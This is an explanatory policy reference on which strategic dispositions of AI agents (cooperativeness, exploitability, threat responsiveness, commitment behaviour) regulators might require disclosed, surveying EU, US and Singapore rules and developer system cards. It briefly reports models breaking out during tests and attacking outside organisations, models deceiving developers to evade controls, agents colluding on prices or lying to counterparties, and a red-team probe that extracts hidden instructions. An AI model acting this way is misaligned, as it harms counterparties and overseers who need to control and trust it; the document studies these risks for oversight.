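# Which strategic dispositions regulators should require disclosure of before AI agents are deployed

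## What strategic dispositions are and what disclosure before deployment means

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by planning, acting through software tools, observing the result and repeating the cycle. Most agents run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Companies use them for internal work and, increasingly, to deal with outsiders. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press article, describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, while companies are still deciding how much authority to give them.

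Suppose a food manufacturer is about to let an AI agent buy its packaging from agents that work for the suppliers. Before the first offer goes out, someone has to decide what the manufacturer, and perhaps other people too, should know about the buying agent. Checking that it can read a contract and check an invoice is easier than finding out whether it will give in when a supplier threatens to withhold a delivery, or keep a promise after a better offer arrives. Developers also haven't settled how such agents should behave. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic, before launching its own negotiating agents, has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party.

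The manufacturer cannot solve the problem by supervising its own agent more closely. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, warns that some failures emerge from interactions between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

Disclosure before deployment is one possible response. The developer, which trains the model, or the deployer, which puts an agent built on it to work, tests how the agent tends to behave towards others and reports the results before the agent deals with any outside party. A stricter rule would also keep agents off the market unless they passed a test. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), for instance, proposes a certificate that would approve the rules governing a group of agents only if measured rates of exploitation and collapse stayed below stated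 limits.

### Four dispositions

A strategic disposition is how an agent tends to act when the outcome also depends on others whose interests differ from its own. Four such dispositions are candidates for disclosure.

Cooperativeness is the tendency to choose actions that benefit all parties when each could gain by not doing so. For example, two manufacturers might share a loading bay, each with an agent that books slots for its lorries. A cooperative agent books only the slots it needs. Either agent could instead book twice as many, just in case, and leave the other firm's drivers waiting. If both did so, the bay would stand half empty while lorries queued outside.

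Exploitability is how much a counterparty (the agent, person or firm on the other side) can gain at the agent's expense by adapting to its behaviour. If the packaging buyer raises its offer by 2 percent every time a supplier refuses, a supplier who notices will keep refusing to push the price up. No single exchange looks wrong because the loss comes from the pattern, and it will appear only when a counterparty looks for that pattern.

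Threat responsiveness is how an agent's behaviour changes when someone threatens harm unless it complies. Suppose a supplier's agent says it will withhold Friday's delivery unless the buyer pays 8 percent more. The buyer's agent may concede, refuse and look elsewhere, or retaliate by cancelling other orders. Refusing may stop the production line, but the supplier's agent may make more threats if the buyer's agent concedes. AI agents can also face threats that no human buyer would. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) mention hacking an agent's systems to limit its resources. They want AI systems to be designed so that they don't use coercion or give in to it.

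Commitment behaviour covers which promises and threats an agent makes, and whether it carries them out when doing so leaves it worse off. In March the buying agent promises to take 10,000 boxes a month at a fixed price until December. In June a rival supplier offers the same boxes for a fifth less. Keeping the promise cost the agent nothing before that offer, so its record up to then reveals little about whether it will keep the promise now. Hammond and colleagues define "commitment" more strictly, as a course of action that an actor cannot abandon or can abandon only at a significant loss, and they call it credible when others believe the actor will follow through. An assurance in a chat window does not meet that definition by itself.

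The four overlap. An agent that always keeps its word can be exploited if others can talk it into bad promises. Hammond and colleagues give the human example of Red Lobster, an American restaurant chain whose "Endless Shrimp" offer some people blamed for its bankruptcy. Credibility also helps extortionists. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is more effective when the victim trusts the attacker to restore them. But a firm policy of never paying is also a commitment, and it may discourage the attack.

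None of the four dispositions is desirable in every setting. Agents that cooperate on behalf of competing sellers, for example, may be fixing prices at their customers' expense. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* has a much longer list, which includes exploitability, keeping commitments and making threats, but not responding to threats. It takes no position on which properties are desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it works. A disclosure therefore describes an agent, and whether the description is alarming is a separate judgement.

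### Able to deceive, inclined to deceive

An agent's dispositions are what it tends to do, as distinct from its capabilities, which are what it can do. For example, an agent may be able to deceive a supplier by inventing a competing offer to push the price down, but never do it. Another may try this at every opportunity, but too clumsily to be believed.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, work out what it would take to measure either one. Their starting point is a wine glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile although nothing is happening to it, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. To measure fragility, one holds the glass constant and varies the force. For an AI system they write the quantity of interest as p(v | π, θ): the probability of a behaviour v, given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system.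 For a capability, the features to vary are those that make the task harder. For a propensity, their word for a tendency, they are those that make the behaviour more or less attractive. (They use "disposition" for both kinds of property; here a strategic disposition is always a tendency.)

For the invented offer, a capability test would make the lie harder to tell, for example by adding a suspicious supplier or paperwork that the story must not contradict. A test of the disposition would vary how much the agent could gain by lying, whether anyone could check the lie, and how strongly the agent's instructions stress winning. The result is a curve showing how often the agent lies as these conditions change. A report that an agent lied in 3 of 100 trials gives one point on that curve, and a reader who does not know what was at stake in those trials can do little with the number. Voudouris and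 colleagues admit that no mature theory yet identifies which features of a situation matter for AI systems, so whoever designs such a test is partly guessing what to vary.

A lack of capability can also be mistaken for a tendency. An agent may cooperate only because it never noticed that it could gain by doing otherwise. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that cooperation caused by strategic incompetence could give false reassurance, because a more competent successor might see the opportunity and take it. Exploitability fits the division least well of the four. A buyer that overpays may be too trusting, which is a tendency, or too weak a reasoner to see what the supplier is doing, which is a lack of capability. These problems need different remedies even when the buyer loses the same amount.

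### A worked example: the prisoner's dilemma

The share of occasions on which an agent cooperates is not enough to describe most of its strategic dispositions, and a small game shows why.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. A player therefore scores more in that round by defecting, whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two defectors each score less than two cooperators.

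Suppose two agents each play two ten-round matches, one against a counterparty that always cooperates and one against a counterparty that always defects. The first agent always cooperates. The second uses a rule known as tit for tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its counterparty did in the previous round.

| Agent | Counterparty | Agent's score | Counterparty's score | Rounds in which the agent cooperates |
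|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Copies the last move | Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 0 | 50 | 10 of 10 |
| Copies the last move | Always defects | 9 | 14 | 1 of 10 |

Against a cooperator, both agents cooperate 100 percent of the time and score 30. Against the defector, the first agent scores 0 and the defector scores 50. The copying agent loses the opening round 0 to 5, then each side scores 1 point in each of the other nine rounds. It finishes with 9 points, one fewer than constant defection would have earned, and the defector gets only 14. A cooperation rate measured among cooperators therefore does not show how exploitable an agent is.

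Testing against a constant defector measures exploitability only crudely, because exploitability depends on how much a counterparty can gain by adapting to the agent. Against the copying agent, constant defection earns the counterparty 14 points, while plain cooperation would earn 30. A counterparty that knows the game ends after ten rounds does best by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round, when the agent has no chance to answer. It then earns 32 points and the agent earns 27. Adapting therefore gains the counterparty 2 points over plain cooperation against the copying agent, and 20 against the unconditional cooperator. To measure these gains, a tester needs opponents that search for weaknesses, because a fixed set of opponents may miss them.

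The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, separates cooperativeness from pure altruism because the difference is decisive for a company choosing an agent. The Foundation expects that few firms would deploy an agent that cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma. It wants agents that can achieve mutual benefit even when others try to exploit them.

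### Where a disclosure would appear

Developers already produce three kinds of document that could report such findings. One is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known problems. Shorter or older versions are called model cards, which Hammond and colleagues describe as recording how a model was produced, how well it performs and what it is for. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that standardized documents like these let people compare systems and contest developers' claims, and it proposes a counterpart for deployed agents.

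A safety framework is a developer's policy on which risks it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. It applies across models, whereas a system card describes one release. *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), by the research organisation METR, is a sample written as if by an imaginary developer. A framework could commit a company to testing for exploitability, but it would not contain the test results.

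The Model Report comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models. Developers that sign the code give the report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, before putting a model on the market. The report describes the model, gives test results with samples of the model's output, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must also cover the model's capabilities and propensities. The code lists deception as both, according to *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

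These documents have different readers, and a finding that is useful to one reader can cause harm if another sees it. Regulators can receive unpublished material, compare developers' results, and intervene. Deployers use the documents to decide whether to buy an agent, how much money to let it spend, and when a person must approve a deal. The public includes researchers and journalists, but also every counterparty the agent deals with, such as a supplier. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists model providers, downstream deployers, regulators and civil society observers as the people for whom the EU code is mainly relevant, but does not list counterparties.

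That supplier may be the most attentive reader. Suppose the disclosure reports that the packaging buyer usually concedes when someone threatens a late delivery. The regulator learns of a weakness and the manufacturer learns to keep a human on such calls, but the supplier learns that the threat usually works. Disclosing that the agent keeps its promises even to its own disadvantage would instead help the agent, because a promise is useful to it only if the counterparty believes it. The EU code already gives different readers different information to some degree. The AI Office gets the full Model Report, while the public gets at most a summary, from which developers may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

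### Whose disposition is it?

System cards and Model Reports mainly describe models, but the manufacturer deploys an agent. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a "harness" that turns the model's outputs into actions, and a "scaffold" of further software that supplies tools, memory and other services. Each part can change how the agent behaves towards others. A model told to get the lowest price this quarter may bluff, but it may not if told that the firm hopes to keep the supplier for ten years. If the model is given a tool that looks up market prices, a bluff that previously worked on it may fail.

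A strategic disposition therefore belongs to a model together with its instructions and tools, and a test result holds only for the model version, instructions, tools and field of use that were tested. Several of the schemes above reflect this. The European Commission's code treats versions with different tools as versions of one model and calls for an updated Model Report when new tools materially change the model's propensities. The profile in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* is no longer valid after a material change. *Institutional Red-Teaming* goes furthest, calling for a new certification after any change to the model, prompt, resources or rules, on the view that a new deployment can reuse the test procedure but not the earlier numbers.

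This makes it hard to say who should do the reporting. The developer has testing staff and access to the model, but cannot foresee every set of instructions its customers will write. The food manufacturer wrote the instructions and chose the tools, but may never have tested an AI system.

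## What laws and codes require developers to disclose

A food manufacturer that uses an AI agent to buy packaging has almost no obligation to disclose how the agent bargains. Laws that require disclosure about advanced AI mostly bind the companies that train the largest models. The harms they describe, such as biological attacks and the sabotage of critical infrastructure, are far more serious than overpaying for packaging. Some of the wording is broader than those examples, however, and the European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring a report on how AI systems behave with one another.

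### Who has to report under the EU code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. A provider is the company that places a model on the market, usually its developer. Providers can show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it by other means.

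The safety chapter applies to few of these companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have duties under the chapter, according to a statement that the Future of Life Institute reprints with the text. They also warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

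A more important limit for agents is that the chapter covers models but not the systems that other companies build on them. Signatories must consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. But a manufacturer that rents a model, writes its own instructions and uses the resulting agent to negotiate has no duties under the chapter.

The distinction between model and system matters less when one company makes both. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. If OpenAI sold a purchasing agent that ran on an OpenAI model, the AI Office would supervise both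 the agent and the model. National authorities would generally supervise the agent that the manufacturer built itself.

The supplier on the other side learns very little from these disclosure rules. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that new transparency duties under Article 50 of the Act also began to apply in August, including a duty to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A sales manager at the supplier should therefore know that the buyer is a machine, but will not learn how it bargains.

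### How dealings between agents enter a risk assessment

An appendix to the code's safety chapter lists ten propensities, or tendencies. Two directly concern other AI systems: "colluding" with them, and mis-coordination or conflict with them. Both are relevant to cooperativeness. Conflict could also include how an agent responds to a threat, although the code does not define "conflict".

The list covers commitment behaviour only by implication. It includes a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to deceive, and the glossary defines deception broadly enough to include any behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. An agent that habitually made promises it was going to break would fit that definition. The list also includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to the legally protected interests of the people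 affected. A buying agent that broke a signed contract because a rival supplier was cheaper might qualify, but one that dropped an informal assurance probably would not.

The list has no entry for exploitability. The closest entry, in a neighbouring list of other risk sources, is vulnerability to the "adversarial removal of guardrails", which refers to attackers stripping away a model's safeguards. That doesn't cover a supplier who keeps refusing an agent's offers because refusing pushes the price up, since the supplier removes no safeguards.

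Listing a propensity has limited force because signatories consider the list only after compiling risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk, treating the listed propensities as "potential systemic risk sources". Finally, they decide which risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

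A single purchasing agent that gives in to threats when buying packaging costs one manufacturer money, which would not count as a systemic risk. It would be more serious if thousands of purchasing agents ran on one model and all conceded to the same threat, since anyone who discovered it could use it against all of them. Collusion among pricing agents across a whole industry might also count as systemic, because the code's examples of relevant risks include risks to economic security. But the signatory makes the initial judgement. If it concludes that collusion by its model poses no systemic risk, the chapter does not require it to test for collusion.

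Signatories have no such discretion over four risks the code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of these is about interaction between agents. Harmful manipulation is the closest, but it means distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or those who make high-stakes decisions. It does not cover a bluff aimed at a supplier's AI sales agent, because the target is not human and the decision is not high-stakes.

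Even where a propensity is assessed, it need not affect the decision to release the model. For the four specified risks, the code requires signatories to define risk tiers by a model's capabilities, and they "may additionally incorporate model propensities". A model that became twice as inclined to collude, with no change in its abilities, could therefore stay in the same tier.

### What the AI Office receives, and when

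In the Model Report, the provider can describe a model's propensities at a high level but must explain how they differ from those of its other models. The provider must also state how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message). If a provider writes that its model should keep promises to third parties, the AI Office can compare that intention with the test results.

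Measure 7.3 requires signatories to hand over all results of evaluations "relevant to understanding the systemic risks stemming from the model". For each evaluation, they must describe the tasks, the scoring, how they drew out the model's full abilities and, where it applies, how people did on the same test. They must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a developer from picking the most flattering samples.

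Five random transcripts are unlikely to reveal a rare behaviour. If an agent breaks its word in 3 percent of trials, the chance that none of the five shows a broken promise is about 86 percent (0.97^5). The AI Office would need around 100 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. It can ask for more samples, and developers must supply any individual transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but someone first has to suspect the behaviour.

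The qualification about relevance also leaves a lot out. A developer might run its model through a thousand simulated negotiations and find that it gives in under pressure. The developer has to include those results in the Model Report only if they help to explain a systemic risk.

Measure 7.7 calls for the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. However, if the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version at once. The interim version must explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape. It need not include the description of propensities or the evaluation results, which are the parts most relevant to the model's dispositions,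 so a model can be on sale for up to three weeks before the signatory delivers them.

Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. Examples include a material change in the model's propensities, a change in how companies build the model into AI systems, and a near miss. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. A signatory must also update the report for each of its most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it is no riskier than a model that has already passed. This is sensible for dispositions that shift with each round of training, but it depends on the developer noticing the shift,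 and a developer that never measured how its model responds to threats will not know that the response has changed.

The duty to publish a summary is much narrower. It applies only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. It does not have to include the list of propensities. A model that is no riskier than an approved predecessor needs no public summary. Developers include anything else in a system card by choice or because another law requires it.

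### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. As Wilson Sonsini explains, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

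The power to evaluate could matter most for strategic dispositions, because the AI Office need not rely on the developer's choice of tests. According to the summary of the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. In principle, those experts could test how a model bargains against opponents that search for its weaknesses. The Commission may evaluate a model only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. Under Article 93, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, it may request measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can separately request measures to bring a provider into line with its basic legal duties.

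Resources are another constraint. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. According to a European Parliament summary, the amended law obliges the Commission to give the Office adequate people, money and equipment, but whether it does will depend on future budgets. For now, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical "compliance dialogues" with providers and use its formal powers only when those dialogues are not enough.

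*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that models from both companies reached the internet during tests and broke into outside organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October 2026 and was still assessing their replies on 6 December. People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

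The AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. The same uncertainty affects any rule about testing before release, because developers would measure an agent's response to threats in a similar setting. If the exemption is broad, the Commission may have little power over those experiments until the model comes to market.

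### Reports after something goes wrong

A regulator could also learn about an agent's dispositions from incident reports. Under the code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from when the provider learns of its model's involvement. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, the deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

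These reports can reveal more than a Model Report. They must trace the chain of events and identify the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs that produced those outputs. If two agents managing parts of an electricity grid threatened each other until one cut the supply, the provider would have to report what it knew about each threat and its model's response, even if no test designer had anticipated the scenario.

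Incident-reporting rules cover only certain kinds of harm. Harm from a cartel of pricing agents does not fit easily into any of the listed categories. Nor do the losses of a purchasing agent whose suppliers have learned to exploit it, unless those losses amount to serious harm to property. The rules are designed around discrete events, while commercial harm from strategic behaviour tends to be spread thinly over many transactions.

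According to Orrick's account of the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office will also receive serious incident reports about the AI systems it now supervises. A company that sells agents built on its own model will therefore report incidents with the model and with the agent to the same authority.

### The United States: two state laws and three bills

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, before or when they release a new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. Unlike the EU code, California's law makes publication the default,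 although developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information.

Developers have to assess only catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The qualifying conduct includes acts that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretences, if a person committed them. Extortion works by threats, and false pretences can include false promises, so the law covers part of what this reference calls commitment behaviour, but only when the potential harm is that large. The definition does not cover how an agent responds to threats from others.

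Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. One type of incident is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deceiving a supplier does not count, because the legislature was concerned with models that escape their developer's supervision. An agent can lie to every counterparty while fully obeying its developer.

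New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's rules on what large developers must publish, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state requires the deployer of a bargaining agent to report anything about the agent.

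By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, with a system for evaluating models and the power to block dangerous ones, and leave stricter state laws in force. They differ in how much happens before a model is released. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

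The SAFE AI Act draft also offers the most to counterparties. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would not require disclosure, but a developer that might have to pay for its agent's threats has a reason to find out how often the agent makes them. Whether federal evaluators would test for such behavior would depend largely on how a new regulator designed the evaluations.

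Until one of these bills passes, there is no general federal duty to report AI incidents. California's law lets the state accept compliance with a future federal scheme that meets an equivalent standard.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore has produced the most direct official advice on how agents behave together, but none of it is binding. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. That includes the food manufacturer, which is also among the intended readers of the framework that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government.

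Version 1.5, published in May 2026, added a discussion of risks from several agents acting at once. Miscoordination arises when agents on the same task interpret a user's intention differently. Conflict arises when agents pursue different goals, such as when a customer-service agent grants refunds to settle complaints while a revenue-protection agent blocks them. In its example of collusion, pricing agents at different firms monitor each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to.

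The framework advises deployers to test agents both individually and together before deployment, looking for "competitive behaviours" and for what happens to the other agents if an attacker compromises one. It also recommends repeating the tests in realistic conditions with small changes to the inputs.

One case study comes close to testing exploitability. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited to see whether staff could obtain data they had no right to see. The testers logged in under seven accounts with different permissions and worked gradually towards forbidden subjects over several turns of conversation. They also exploited the system's tendency to be helpful by typing in partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them. A supplier might well use the same method to discover a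 buying agent's price limit. However, the test examined whether the agent would reveal information, and an agent that protects its data may still negotiate poorly.

IMDA concedes that testing becomes harder once agents from different companies interact, because a deployer usually cannot look inside the other side's system. The manufacturer can test its buying agent against simulated suppliers, but not against the agents its real suppliers will use next month.

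The framework relies on contracts for disclosure. Under it, deployers should require transparency from outside vendors, for instance through "disclosures on agent capabilities and data handling practices". A manufacturer that followed this exactly would ask what the agent can do and where its data goes, but would not learn whether the agent gives in to threats. Users should be told what actions an agent can take, what data it can access and what their own responsibilities are. The framework sets up no reporting to a regulator and no disclosure to counterparties.

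*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the outcome of an international meeting in Singapore in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann call it a scientific consensus and expressly not a policy document. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The sixth is "multi-agent stability", a system's ability to withstand failures caused by interactions between its agents, such as feedback loops and cascading errors. The report describes this principle as one of the most recently developed in the field.

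The principle divides the work between agent developers and deployers in a way that the EU code does not. Agent developers should set the rules by which agents delegate tasks and share context, and model how errors could spread through the system. Deployers should test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent was judged safe on its own. Some jobs are shared, including tests across deployments that use the same models or tools. On this view, neither the model's developer nor the manufacturer alone can answer for the buying agent.

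However, stability is different from all four dispositions. A group of agents can be stable while one member steadily exploits the rest, and a price cartel may be very stable. The companion report also leaves out a problem that matters a great deal for bargaining. Casper and Mindermann note that its controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals while "functioning exactly as engineered". An agent that bullies suppliers because its training rewarded low prices would belong to the second group.

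### The regimes compared

In the table, "named" means a text mentions the disposition or a clear example of it. "Implied" means a broader term could cover it, and "open" means the answer would depend on evaluations that have not been designed yet. Even a "named" entry does not mean that anyone has to measure the disposition and report the result.

| Regime | Legal force in December 2026 | Cooperativeness | Exploitability | Threat responsiveness | Commitment behaviour |
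|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Named: collusion, mis-coordination, conflict | Absent | Implied: conflict | Implied: deception, lawlessness |
| California SB 53 | In force | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied: extortion, theft by false pretences |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied, much as in California |
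| IMDA framework, Singapore | Guidance | Named: collusion, conflict, competitive behaviour | Implied: manipulation of agents | Absent | Absent |
| Singapore Consensus, multi-agent stability | Scientific consensus | Named: coordination failures, conflict, collusion | Implied: adversarial interactions between agents | Implied: conflict | Absent |
| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act draft | Proposals | Open | Open | Open | Open |

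## What developers publish about how their agents treat others

Hardly any law requires a company to report how its agent bargains, so prospective buyers depend on what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed that material for 30 widely used agents. Its cut-off date was 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect, so it mostly records voluntary disclosures.

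### The AI Agent Index

The team started with 95 candidates, found by running research queries on chatbots. To stay on the list, an agent had to work with little supervision, plan towards a broad goal, change things outside the chat window and cope with vague instructions. It also had to be important, either because it attracted heavy public interest or because its developer was worth at least $1 billion or appeared on one of several lists of leading AI companies. Finally, it had to be a general-purpose product usable without programming skills. An agent sold only for negotiating with suppliers would not qualify, although a company could build one with several of the products that qualified.

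Seven of the authors then filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price and emergency stop. They used public documents, websites and demos, and ran no tests. Each author handled the same fields for every agent, which made the entries more consistent, and a second author checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23 percent replied, and four developers made substantive comments.

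Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lists them as guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment), risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for people who report bugs, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields were empty.

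| Type of agent | Number of agents | Empty safety fields, according to the paper | Share empty, according to the university's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants that can use tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) | 43% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 64% |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) | 63% |

The paper and the announcement differ on whether browser or enterprise agents disclosed least. The sample has only five browser agents, so a single field changes their figure by 2.5 percentage points, and the ranking between these two groups means little. In both, chat assistants disclosed more.

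The manufacturer would probably choose from enterprise products, such as HubSpot's Breeze, which let a business build its own agent from templates. HubSpot names the outside firm that tested the product by trying to break into it, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of the methods or results. They add that customers of such products can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

Only four of the 30 agents in the Index had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The Index found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Some of these developers may have run tests and kept the results private, since the Index covers only public information.

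The more basic problem for the manufacturer's suppliers is that none of the eight safety fields covers how an agent treats the other party to a deal. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight, and a developer could match it without writing anything about promises or threats.

Another group of fields, which covers how agents present themselves to the websites and people they deal with, is closer to the subject. For 21 of the 30 agents, the team found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is AI. Six agents use browser signatures that make their traffic look like a person's, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically so that websites can verify their origin. Amazon has threatened legal action over Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, because it did not identify itself as an agent on Amazon's site.

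Identification matters especially for commitment behaviour. If a supplier cannot tell that today's buyer is the agent that broke its word last month, it cannot hold that against the agent.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of the underlying models rather than developers of agents, and it bears only indirectly on strategic dispositions. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tend to publish the results of their capability and risk evaluations but are less open about their methods, whether others could reproduce the results, and whether the test material was also in the training data. A published negotiation score with the same gaps would be hard to trust, because a reader could not rule out that the model had been trained on the same simulated supplier used in the test.

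### What the system cards test

Nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the cards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish for those models are the best available evidence about many other companies' products. However, Staufer and colleagues warn that documents that cover only the model may give buyers and regulators false assurance.

Exploitability comes closest to having an established test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has a section on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Some of the tests use adaptive attackers, who change their approach as they find out what works, much as a supplier does when probing for a buyer's price limit. But an agent should never obey an injected instruction, whereas a supplier's refusal to lower a price is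 a normal move, and the agent has to judge whether to believe it. A model could therefore resist every injection and still raise its offer each time a supplier refuses.

Later cards treat agent safety the same way. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says its "agentic safety" work covers the malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations that an agent runs by itself, and resistance to prompt injection. These tests cover cases where a user has bad intentions or an outsider hijacks the agent. An ordinary negotiation may involve neither, but the manufacturer who wants cheap boxes or the supplier who wants a high price may still do badly because of how the agent behaves.

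Published evidence on whether agents keep their commitments is harder to find. The Opus 4.6 card has a chapter on honesty, with tests on factual questions, facts in several languages and questions with false premises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's newest card, discusses further sections on honesty and self-serving bias. Such tests can catch an agent that misstates a fact, but a test of whether it keeps a sincere promise has to continue after the agent receives a better offer.

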